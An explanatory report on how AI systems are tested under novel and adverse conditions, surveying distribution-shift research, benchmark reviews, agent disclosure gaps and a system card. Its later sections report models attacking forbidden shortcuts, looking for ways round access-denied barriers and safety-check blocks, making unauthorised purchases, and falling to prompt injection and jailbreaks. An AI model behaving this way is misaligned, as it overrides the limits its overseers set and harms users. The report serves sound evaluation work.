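# How AI systems are tested for novel and adverse conditions, and what published evaluations leave out

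## What counts as a novel or adverse condition

Most AI systems in use today learn from examples. A developer collects a large body of data (captioned photographs, web pages, recordings of people driving), adjusts a model until its outputs fit the data, and tests the result before release. The *training distribution* is the range of cases the data came from and how often each kind occurs. Once in use, a system eventually encounters cases that fall outside that range or make its task harder, such as when a camera lens gets dirty, a web service changes its format, or a customer writes in a dialect missing from the training data. Researchers study these situations under overlapping but distinct headings, including robustness, out-of-distribution generalisation and open-world learning. Readers therefore can't learn much from a claim that a system passed a "robustness test" unless they know which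 conditions the test included.

### The held-out test

Researchers usually test a learned model by setting aside a random portion of the data, training the model on the rest, and scoring it on the portion it hasn't seen. Because the split is random, training and test cases come from the same distribution. The test can reveal whether the model has only memorised its training examples, and for decades researchers treated it as the main measure of progress. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that scores on GLUE, a suite of English language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later.

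Many of the high-scoring models relied on shortcuts. In one common task, a model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first or contradicts it. Models could often answer from the second sentence alone, because in data written by crowd workers, a sentence containing a negation tended to be a contradiction. A random split puts this pattern in both the training and test data, so the shortcut also works on the test. The particular split matters too, and Hupkes and colleagues cite work in which models did much worse on new random splits than their published scores on the standard split would suggest.

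A held-out score also estimates average performance over the training distribution, so each kind of case counts only in proportion to its frequency. If one delivery in a thousand happens at night, failing every night delivery lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point, and if no deliveries happen at night, the score doesn't reflect that weakness at all.

### How test conditions can differ from training

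A *distribution shift* is any difference between the cases in the training data and the cases a system receives later. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test deliberately uses cases from a different distribution. If x is an input and y is the correct answer, the distribution of cases is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). A shift can change p(x), which is how often each input occurs, or p(y | x), which describes the right answer for a given input, or both.

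In *covariate shift*, only the inputs change. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs may have to label paintings, but a painted dog is still a dog. The inputs can also stay the same while the correct answer changes. Hupkes and colleagues call this *label shift* (other researchers call it *concept shift*) and give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Label shift is awkward to test because a model that gives the old answer is following its training data, so researchers often avoid the problem by adding the missing context (software or mascara) to the input. Inputs and correct answers can also change together. If a program trained on the prices of city flats ten years ago must now value farmhouses, the buildings are unfamiliar and even the original flats would sell for different prices.

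Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report that image and text datasets mostly show changes in the inputs, while tables of records commonly show changes in how inputs relate to answers. A table usually omits some variables that affect the outcome, and when those change, the right answer for the same row can change too. One popular kind of test uses *perturbations*, which are deliberate changes to an input, an instruction or an environment that leave the right outcome the same, such as blurring a photograph or rewording a question. Running more of these tests doesn't show how a system handles cases where the right outcome has changed.

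Conditions can shift in more ways for an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools or acting on its surroundings. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five components: the starting situation, what the agent observes of it, how the agent's policy produces an action, how the world responds, and what earns a reward. Any of these can differ from training when the agent is deployed, change while it is working, or both. In the paper's experiments with three learning algorithms in small simulated grid worlds, the algorithms ranked differently depending on which component changed. An agent that copes with a new camera view may still fail on a slippery floor. Wibowo and colleagues also measure the immediate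 drop in performance after a change separately from the later recovery, since an agent can do badly on one and well on the other.

All this assumes that the training distribution is known. Outsiders seldom know it for large models trained on text and images from across the web. Hupkes and colleagues use the term *assumed shift* for studies that don't verify a supposed difference between training and test data, sometimes because the researchers have no access to the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, starts from the premise that the line between familiar and unfamiliar data becomes ill-defined at this scale. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for language, for which any natural distribution is hard to define. This uncertainty can lead evaluators to overrate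 a model. It may look robust, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

Creating new test material is a partial remedy, because the material stops being novel once it enters training data. ObjectNet, an image benchmark, used new photographs with varied viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds, so that no model existing at the time could have trained on them. Yu and colleagues point out that training data collected later may well include those photographs.

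### Novel and adverse

Novelty and adversity are easily confused. A *novel condition* is one absent from the training data and, in the strict sense, also unforeseen by the developer. An *adverse condition* makes the task harder or failure more serious. Fog is adverse for a self-driving car, but it isn't novel if the training data include a thousand foggy mornings. A newly designed road sign that only tells cyclists where to park is novel but doesn't affect the driving.

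*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) measures novelty and harm to performance separately. A state of the world is novel to a system if it differs from every state the system has experienced by more than some threshold, under a measure of dissimilarity that depends on the task. The framework measures harm to performance as *regret*, the loss from the action the system took minus the loss from the best action available.

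The researchers' worked example is CartPole, a toy problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The program chose each push by simulating what would happen next, and the researchers changed the physics of the world without updating the simulation. When they altered gravity or the length of the pole, within reasonable limits, the program balanced the pole as well as before. Its predictions were wrong, but the changes did not affect which push was correct. A constant sideways force did, and performance fell further as the force grew. Once that force exceeded the strength of the cart's own pushes, the pole was bound to fall whatever the program did. Such falls would lower the program's raw success rate, whereas regret measures only the gap between what it did and the best it could have done.

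Boult and colleagues also include novelty that a system handles well without detecting it, and novelty that its sensors cannot pick up. Good performance under a new condition therefore does not prove that the system noticed it. It also matters how large a difference must be to count as novel. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a model that assumes missiles fly at most 50 km and then encounters one that flies 51 km, which is technically new but probably of no consequence. Evaluators could claim a great deal of novelty for a test full of such conditions but learn very little from it.

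Novelty is also relative to the system. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) notes that an object can be new to one agent and familiar to another. It also distinguishes novelty from surprise, because a rare event can surprise an agent that has encountered it before. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA described in *NovPhy* (2023), defines a situation as novel when it violates an assumption, stated or not, in the agent's model of the world.

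Car makers use a related grid. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) explains that the safety standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The aim is to shrink the class that is both hazardous and unknown. "Known" refers to the manufacturer's knowledge, which need not match the contents of the training data, since engineers may know about snow but have no recordings of it.

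### Four levels of test

Tests fall into four levels, depending on whether a condition is in the training data and whether the tester or the developer knows of it. For example, a robot that delivers parcels along the pavements of one city might be trained on recordings from spring to autumn.

At the lowest level, the developer scores the robot on trips picked at random from those same recordings. A good result suggests that the robot will manage ordinary days in that city, as long as conditions there don't change.

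At the next level, the tester works through a list of perturbations, such as a smeared lens, a heavier parcel, or ten seconds without satellite positioning. Some of these are *fault injection*, which means making a component or tool fail on purpose to see how the system responds. In each case, the robot should still deliver the parcel to the correct door. These tests are repeatable, and the tester can gradually raise the severity to find the point at which the robot fails. Their weakness is that a developer who has the list can train on it, and a smeared lens is then no longer novel, although it is still adverse.

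At the third level, the developer withholds a condition from training, for example by keeping every recording of snow out of the training data and then testing the robot in snow. Snow is then new to the model, but the developer may have chosen the robot's wheels and sensors with winter in mind. Information about the test condition can also leak in less visibly, as when the developer builds ten versions and keeps the one that did best in snow. Yu and colleagues credit DomainBed, a benchmark that holds out one kind of image at a time, with showing how much performance can rise when researchers tune their settings on the test data.

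At the fourth level, somebody else picks the condition and the developer learns of it only afterwards. An example could be a street carnival where people in animal costumes try to ride on the robot. Only this level directly tests conditions the developer did not foresee, and it is the hardest to run. Outsiders can try only the conditions they think of, and each one stops being unforeseen once the developer hears about it. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that a complete model of the real world is infeasible in scenario-based testing. ISO 21448 accordingly treats known and unknown hazards differently. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that manufacturers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but must argue from statistics that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation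 of residual risk* (2025) lists exploration on real roads and long-term fleet testing among the recommended methods for unknown scenarios. The standard also requires monitoring after release.

The levels rank tests by how unfamiliar the condition is, not how difficult. A robot that gets through the carnival without trouble may still fail when its lens is badly smeared.

### Failing gracefully

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, distinguishes safe from unsafe failure and safe from unsafe success. A robot that delivers a parcel on time by crossing on a red light has succeeded unsafely. *Graceful failure* means that someone or something notices the failure, the system defers, the harm is limited, and recovery remains possible.

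The system, or a monitor attached to it, must first detect that something is going wrong. This depends largely on *calibration*, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the judgements a well-calibrated system makes at 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten should be correct. A system that is well calibrated on familiar cases may not be after a shift. Yu and colleagues describe models that learn a correlation that holds for the majority group in the training data. Such models can fail on a minority group while their confidence remains high.

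A warning is useful only if behaviour changes in response. The usual change is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act, or handing the case to a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats well-judged deferral as a capability, because too little deferral turns uncertainty into physical risk and too much makes the machine useless. Any scoring rule therefore has to penalise both. A handover is also of little use if the operator lacks the time or information to take control.

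A system can often limit harm by stopping, but stopping immediately is sometimes dangerous. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that a robot arm with a heavy load may have to secure it first. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road is in the path of traffic. The system also has to respond before the hazard becomes irreversible, so tests should measure the delay between fault and reaction.

Recovery is the easiest part to assume. *Physical AI* calls for evidence that the cause of the trouble is gone before a machine returns to normal operation. If fog made the delivery robot pull over, clear sensor readings would count as evidence, but a minute's wait would not. A system can also detect every problem correctly and still never resume normal operation. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage system built on language models, records detection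 of degraded evidence and recovery from it as separate outcomes.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how AI systems perform in such conditions comes from several kinds of sources. Reviews of published papers can show how often researchers run these tests, but not how any one system behaves. Developers' own disclosures, mainly the *system cards* that report a model's evaluations at release, cover the products people actually use, but the developer decides what to include. Controlled tests on data vary one thing at a time, so they can identify the cause of a drop in performance, though not how common that cause is outside the laboratory. When an opponent chooses the input, one success proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search doesn't rule out weaknesses that this opponent missed.

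Trials of software agents and physical machines can show errors building up over many steps and whether the system recovers from them. These trials nearly always use a *prespecified task*, with its goal, setting and scoring rule fixed beforehand. Tests that hide the novelty from the developer come closest to novelty in the strict sense, but they cover only a small sample of surprises. Theory can show the limits of what a finite number of trials can establish, if its assumptions hold. Only records of actual use include whatever conditions happen to arise, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect little exposure, cautious use or luck.

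## What reviews of published papers find

Reviewers can estimate how often researchers test AI systems outside the training distribution by selecting papers under a fixed rule and counting those that include such a test. The percentage depends on the selection rule and on what the reviewer accepts as a test. Most existing counts come from medicine and language processing, and they don't all measure the same thing.

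The concern behind these counts predates today's language models. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori, Raji and Schmidt, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers from several branches of machine learning and categorized the evaluation failures they described. Some failures arose within a single benchmark, for instance when researchers reused a test set until their methods fitted it. Others arose beyond the benchmark, when progress on one task didn't carry over to closely related tasks. Because the review relied on surveys, it could show that the same complaints recurred across fields, but not what share of the underlying papers had these problems.

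### Counts from medicine

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined over 50 biomedical foundation models, large models trained on biomedical or health data and usable for many tasks. *Quality of reporting in AI cardiac MRI segmentation studies* (Alabed, Maiter and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 209 studies of programs that outline the heart's chambers, muscle or scar tissue on MRI scans, and checked each study against CLAIM, a 42-item reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) covered 30 peer-reviewed studies of models that summarise patient records.

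| Review | Sample | Tested on external data | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | Over 50 biomedical models | 9.8% | No robustness assessment 31.4%; consistent results across datasets 33.3%; shifted data 5.9%; synthetic data 3.9% |
| Alabed and colleagues | 209 heart MRI studies | 22% | Robustness or sensitivity analysis 61%; failure analysis 32% |
| Bednarczyk and colleagues | 30 summarisation studies | 7% | Failure analysis 20%; patient-safety risk analysis 3%; one out-of-distribution test |

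The percentages from Xian and colleagues fit a total of 51 models, 16 of them with no robustness assessment. Some models had more than one kind of test, so the categories overlap, and at most ten models, or about a fifth, were tested on external, shifted or synthetic data.

The most common evidence of robustness was good performance on several datasets. Xian and colleagues call this a convenient proxy, not a rigorous guarantee, because how the datasets relate to one another is usually unknown. Two collections of chest X-rays might come from similar patients and the same make of scanner, so the second would add little to the first. Or they might differ in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't show which difference caused it. The article is a short comment arguing for a new way to design tests, not a systematic review, so its figures describe the models that Xian and colleagues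 chose to examine.

In the heart MRI review, the share of studies that tested for shifts depends on what counts as a test. A "robustness or sensitivity analysis" appeared in 61 per cent of the studies, but researchers can do a sensitivity analysis by changing one of the model's settings and rerunning it on the same patients. Only 22 per cent of the studies used external data, and most of that came from public datasets, which Alabed and colleagues describe as often small and limited in the range of patients.

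Readers also can't easily judge how different the external patients were, because only 18 per cent of the studies gave enough detail about the demographic and clinical characteristics of their cases. About two-thirds had no failure analysis, so readers learn the program's average accuracy but not which scans it got wrong.

In the summarisation review, every study tested its model on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Two studies also tested on external data, but they scored those summaries only with automated measures and had no clinician read them. Half of the 30 studies used MIMIC, an open collection of American hospital records, and half involved intensive care. A model could therefore do well in many of these papers without summarising notes from a family doctor. With only 30 studies, each accounts for more than three percentage points, so little can be concluded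 from the gap between 7 and 22 per cent external testing.

These rates may not hold outside medicine. A second hospital can supply external data, and medical checklists include external testing, both of which should encourage it, but privacy rules discourage it by making patient records hard to share. All three reviews also rely on what authors reported, and some teams may have run tests they left out. The rates also don't cover commercial products, whose developers publish their own evaluations.

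### Which shifts language researchers test

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed how language-processing researchers test generalisation. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in the field, for titles and abstracts containing a form of the word "generalise". They then classified 619 experiments in 449 papers by their purpose, the kind of generalisation and shift studied, the source of the shifted data, and the stage of training at which the shift occurred.

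The vast majority of experiments studied covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. More than 30 per cent of the studies tested whether a model could move from one domain to another, such as from edited text to noisy online posts. Hupkes and colleagues found the imbalance partly unsurprising, because current methods handle covariate shift more easily than other kinds of shift. The imbalance leaves far less evidence about cases where the correct answer itself has changed.

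Almost half of the studies relied on differences that already existed between datasets, and 11 per cent used entirely generated data. Generated data give the researcher precise control over what changes but are less realistic. More than 20 per cent of the studies with a practical aim used either generated data or an artificial split of natural data, and Hupkes and colleagues question how far such results can inform practical use. They also know of very few studies that directly compare results on natural and artificial shifts, so a good result on one kind of shift is weak evidence about the other.

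The stage at which the shift occurs matters because developers first pretrain a modern language model on a very large general collection of text and then often finetune it on a narrower task. In most of the experiments, the shift was between the training or finetuning data and the test data, and the researcher could inspect both. Far fewer experiments tested a pretrained model directly, which is closer to what happens when someone types a question into a general-purpose system.

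Most assumed shifts, which nobody has verified, occur in experiments of this direct kind. The share of experiments with an assumed shift rose over the five years that Hupkes and colleagues tracked, which they consider a move in the wrong direction. They attribute the rise mainly to the growth of huge training datasets, many of them private. Lack of access can't fully explain it, though, because they also cite work by researchers who had the training data and still presented no extensive analysis of it.

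An assumed shift may well be real, but a separate experiment is needed to rule out that a high score came from familiar material. A low score is also ambiguous, because the test may just have been hard. As more experiments rely on assumed shifts, the number of papers about generalisation can grow faster than knowledge about it.

Because the keyword search selected only papers that mention generalisation, these figures don't show what share of all language-processing papers test for it. The search also misses papers that use other words. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge this problem for work across languages, where papers often use the term "transfer", and for work on fairness, which made up only 3 per cent of their sample. The counts date from 2022.

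More recently, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much narrower area, research on *probes*, which are small models that read a language model's internal activity and predict whether its answer is reliable. A probe could provide the warning a system needs to fail gracefully, but only if it still works on unfamiliar questions. Three of the 16 earlier papers in the survey's table have no out-of-distribution test.

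About half of the surveyed papers tested only one type of shift. The share is 54 per cent in the review's text, but its table appears to mark six of the 13 papers that tested any shift (46 per cent), a difference of one paper. No two of the papers used the same combination of datasets, so their conflicting claims about robustness are hard to compare.

Stacey and colleagues also ran experiments that show why testing one type of shift isn't enough. They trained over 2,000 probes and tested them at several distances from their training data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 matches a perfect judge of reliability. One method, HUQ-SATMD, combines a probe with the probability that the language model gives to its own answer. On short-answer questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.58 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. It scored 0.59 when trained on a mixture of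 other datasets, but −0.14, which is worse than chance, when trained on a single other dataset for the same task.

Researchers who tried only the mixture would have reported no loss. The language model's own probability, which needs no extra training, scored 0.57 in every setting. Stacey and colleagues found that earlier papers tended to use the milder shifts, where robustness is easier to achieve.

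### How benchmarks choose their questions

The way questions are chosen can make a benchmark differ from real use, even when its authors never intended to test a shift. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined this across 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six machine learning and language processing conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out papers that didn't fit, and 29 expert reviewers judged the remaining 522. The main subject was *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures what its authors claim it measures.

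Bean and colleagues report that 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks relied solely on convenience sampling, which means taking questions from data that are easy to obtain. They report that a further 27.0 per cent relied on it in part, but elsewhere in the paper they give 27.0 per cent as the overall figure. Only 17.1 per cent used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

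Their example of the harm is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark built from old AIME papers has the same simple numbers, so a high score wouldn't predict how a model does with larger ones, which language models struggle with. Nobody set out to exclude difficult arithmetic, but the benchmark doesn't test how a model handles a user's problem with awkward numbers.

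Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters for robustness, which is usually measured as a difference between two scores. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 200 ordinary questions correctly and 76 per cent of 200 different questions from a new source. The standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.76 × 0.24/200), or about 4.1 percentage points, so the four-point drop could easily be due to chance. Without that calculation, one reader might report that the new source hurt the model and another that it had almost no effect, and the data wouldn't show which was right.

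Of the papers, 53.4 per cent presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. The standard for this evidence was fairly low, since authors could meet it by suggesting that their design better captured what users want. Fewer papers, 31.2 per cent, compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is closer to what someone deciding whether to deploy a model would need.

All these percentages involve some judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

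Bean and colleagues recommend adding questions that target known weaknesses, for example by wording the same question several ways, because small changes in phrasing can alter a model's answers. They don't report how many of the 445 benchmarks already do this, so their review provides little information about how often researchers test under changed conditions, though it provides a lot about how carefully they build tests.

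### Whether the tests resemble real use

Even a paper devoted to robustness may test conditions that would rarely arise. For *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) searched medical and technical databases and two preprint servers for studies that had tested the robustness of language models on medical questions or decisions. Of the 5,331 distinct records they found, 33 met their criteria. None of the 33 appeared in 2023, six appeared in 2024, and 27 appeared in the first three quarters of 2025.

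Two physicians classified each study, counting a test as plausible if a clinician could ask the same thing in routine work, even if the question contained a mistake. Of the 33 studies, 11 were plausible, 19 were not, and three mixed the two. Fifteen of the 19 were implausible because they set out to deceive the model, for example by asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right or by hiding instructions in a medical image. Three others used inputs that no clinic would produce, such as a case description with the important medical terms replaced by a placeholder. Nineteen of the 33 studies involved medical experts, but only eight of those were plausible.

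Some of the classifications are open to dispute. Chang and colleagues put a study of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice in the implausible group, though small talk is common in consultations. They describe their results as emerging patterns rather than stable estimates, and 20 of the 33 studies were preprints at the time of their search.

Deceptive tests are still useful because they can expose a weakness that ordinary questions would miss and that someone may eventually exploit. Chang and colleagues want both kinds of test, because a model that resists deliberate trickery may still mishandle a patient who misremembers a dose. They also note that nearly all of the studies tested responses to single prompts. A diagnosis usually develops over time, as new results arrive and the doctor revises an earlier view. A model might answer the first question well but fail to revise its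 answer at the third, and single-prompt tests would not detect this.

Xian and colleagues make a similar criticism of tests that search for the smallest change that makes a model fail. Such a test might limit how many characters can be altered in a patient's record, but the altered record may still not look like one a clinic would produce. Xian and colleagues propose that developers first list the conditions that matter most for a task, then test those.

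One worked example is a chatbot that handles requests for over-the-counter medicines. The list of test conditions includes typing errors, missing patient information, harmful drug combinations, conversations of up to 12 turns, and questions about drugs that don't exist. Several entries allow or require the chatbot to refuse. It may decline a request if the patient won't supply enough information, and it must decline to provide prescription drugs. The test can therefore score a correct refusal as a success, whereas a count of completed requests would score it as a failure.

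The proposal would make tests more relevant, but not necessarily more novel. Xian and colleagues focus on the ways a system's inputs commonly degrade, and developers can list only those they anticipate. They also observe that current robustness tests don't include the realistic uncertainty of medical decisions. They suggest, for example, showing a model a chest X-ray and asking it to diagnose a knee injury, to test whether it detects that it lacks the necessary information.

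### General conferences and agents

There appears to be no recent count of how often papers at the general machine-learning conferences test beyond the training distribution. Bean and colleagues drew on those conferences but selected papers that introduce benchmarks, so their sample would exclude most papers that introduce a new model or training method. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety published between 2018 and 2026, but chose to compare them in prose rather than tally them.

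Part of their reason is that studies with similar names can measure different things. For example, the success rate of an attack depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and who judges whether an attempt worked. The counts from heart imaging, patient records and probes are hard to average for the same reason. An external test may mean a second hospital in one field and a second set of trivia questions in another, so a combined percentage would have no clear meaning.

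For agents, the closest thing to a count is *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which compares safety benchmarks in a table of 45 entries and sorts them by the main risk each addresses. Robustness is the only risk category without a benchmark devoted to it. None of the benchmarks systematically tests whether an agent behaves consistently when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning, or whether an early error spreads through a multi-step plan. Some address robustness in passing. For example, AgentDojo measures how much an agent's usefulness declines under attack, and a few others report how results vary between runs.

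Researchers may be testing agents under difficult conditions despite the zero in this table. The comparison covers only safety benchmarks, and a researcher who breaks a tool to see whether an agent can still finish an ordinary job may not describe that as safety work. The count does identify a weakness in how safety benchmarks assign scores, since most judge one action or outcome from a single attempt. An agent that refuses a dangerous request one day and carries it out the next will be scored as safe or unsafe depending on the day of the test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* suggests that such inconsistency may be among the most common failures in real use, but single-attempt benchmarks can't measure how common it is.

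## What developers disclose about released systems

The reviews of published papers leave out most commercial products. Outsiders who want to know how such a product behaves when a tool breaks have to start from what the developer chose to release.

### Thirty agents and their public record

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) compiles public information on 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The agents were selected from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that anyone can obtain and set up without programming skill, and it had to carry out at least three steps with outside tools on its own. Either the agent or its developer also had to be prominent. The final list has 12 chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for jobs like updating customer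 records.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using documentation, websites, demos and papers, and ran no tests of their own. Each researcher covered the same fields for every agent, which helps keep the coding consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that the item didn't exist.

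Of the 1,350 entries, 227 had no public information, and most of those gaps were about safety. Eight safety fields cover guardrails, isolation of the agent from other systems, risk evaluation, safety evaluation, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. Across 30 agents, these fields make 240 entries, of which 135, or 56 per cent, had no public information, compared with about 8 per cent of all other entries.

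Information was missing from 66 per cent of safety entries for the business platforms, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Staufer and colleagues found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about third-party testing for 23. Only Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex had documented third-party tests.

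Most of the 30 agents run on a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which usually comes with a system card. That card may contain little about the finished agent, because a company that adds a browser, a memory and access to customers' email creates ways to fail that the model's developer never tested. Staufer and colleagues name four products with a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though in a case study later in the paper they count only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, those four are also the only ones among the 13 most autonomous agents whose developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

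Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party test or benchmark result specific to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which works through a task with little chance for the user to step in. Perplexity has published research on defending against malicious instructions in web pages, but not on how well Comet resists them. Security researchers found several vulnerabilities to such instructions in Comet during 2025.

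### What an empty field means

An empty field doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. A company may test an agent thoroughly but show the results only to large customers, or keep them private to avoid helping attackers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23 per cent responded at all, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. The others may have had nothing to show, or may not have wanted to share it. The search may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Chinese.

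The total of 135 combines different kinds of gaps. A missing safety evaluation is a gap in disclosure, whereas an empty entry for known incidents could mean that nothing has gone wrong. Filled entries can also lack detail, as they average 14 words. Even a full row wouldn't establish whether the developer tested the agent with broken tools or in a changed environment, because none of the eight fields specifically covers this.

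The Index records some controls that could limit the harm when an agent fails. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, have no documented stop option even though they can act without supervision. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Nine agents have documented isolation from other systems. A documented stop button is weak evidence that an agent fails gracefully, because stopping halfway through a payment may leave the accounts in disorder.

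### Reading a system card

Outsiders can learn far more when a developer publishes a full card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September 2026 with the release of Astra, then the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Many of its results compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table groups some of these results by the condition they concern.

| Condition | Test | Result for Astra |
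|---|---|---|
| Capability | Health questions of the kind clinicians ask | 64.7 points after adjusting for answer length; Sol 60.5 |
| Misuse | Four tests of knowledge that could help a novice make a known biological weapon | Above OpenAI's warning threshold on three |
| Prompt injection | 1,810 attacks hidden in outside content, up to 15 attempts per scenario | At least one success in an estimated 8.5% of cases; Sol 27.0% |
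| Alignment | Very hard security puzzles with a forbidden shortcut | Shortcut attacked in 0% of runs; Sol 55.4% |
| Tool fault | A task that needs web search, with search unavailable | Failed to admit the problem a tenth as often as Sol |
| Changed environment | Security exercise in which internet access seems to be on by accident | Malicious acts against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs |
| Recovery from error | Work continues after a safety check blocks a command | No attempts to get round the block; Sol 5%. Giving up counts as a pass |
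| Unforeseen conditions | Alignment tests built after training ended | New to the model, but chosen by OpenAI |

The table's rows on capability, misuse and attack cover things developers have measured for years. The tests in the lower half are closer to this report's subject, but they are narrower. The broken-search test, which OpenAI calls very simple, scores only whether the model reports in its final message that it couldn't search. This is a fair test of whether a user would notice the failure, but it doesn't measure whether the model found the information some other way, or whether it would detect a search tool that still ran but returned last year's results.

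The card's numbers are easy to misread, partly because they use different units. In a separate internal test of prompt injection (instructions planted in a web page or file to redirect an agent), Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of individual queries. The 8.5 per cent in the table is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.03). The rest of the gap presumably reflects different attacks and scenarios.

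OpenAI built many of its safety tests from conversations in which its existing models had done badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. This selection also favours new models in comparisons, because a new model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will still score higher on questions an old model got wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), on which earlier models score lower partly because the attacks were designed to beat them. Half of the jailbreaks in each set came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, which makes that half a better test of new conditions.

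Test results also depend on the configuration tested. OpenAI ran many of the alignment tests without the filters and monitors used in its products, so the product may do better than the card's results suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers a model that the company releases in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. A result for one form may not hold for the other, or for an agent that another company builds on either.

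### Faults and barriers

OpenAI's most detailed tests of how models handle obstacles examine whether they respect restrictions. In one test, set in various professional workplaces, the model has just run into a barrier such as an "access denied" error or a content restriction. OpenAI counts it as a failure if the model looks for another way to finish the task instead of respecting the barrier. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

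This scoring is sensible for a barrier that somebody put up on purpose, but a test of tool faults would often need to score the same behavior the opposite way. Suppose an agent is preparing an invoice and the currency converter returns an error. If the service has crashed, a good agent uses another source of exchange rates and mentions that it did. If an administrator has blocked the agent from outside services, the same workaround breaks a rule. The two errors may look almost the same to the agent. A model trained to stop at every error would do well on OpenAI's test but be of little use on an unreliable network, so readers need results for both deliberate barriers and tool faults before drawing conclusions about recovery. Independent researchers have measured how agents handle broken tools.

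OpenAI's workplace simulations come closer to testing both at once, because every task has a safe route to completion. The model works in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management programs. Its instructions are ambiguous, and several files or contacts look similar. Without further guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4 per cent. The version users normally get comes with a written policy on when to ask for confirmation. With that policy, Sol's rate fell to 8.0 per cent and Astra's only to 3.0 per cent.

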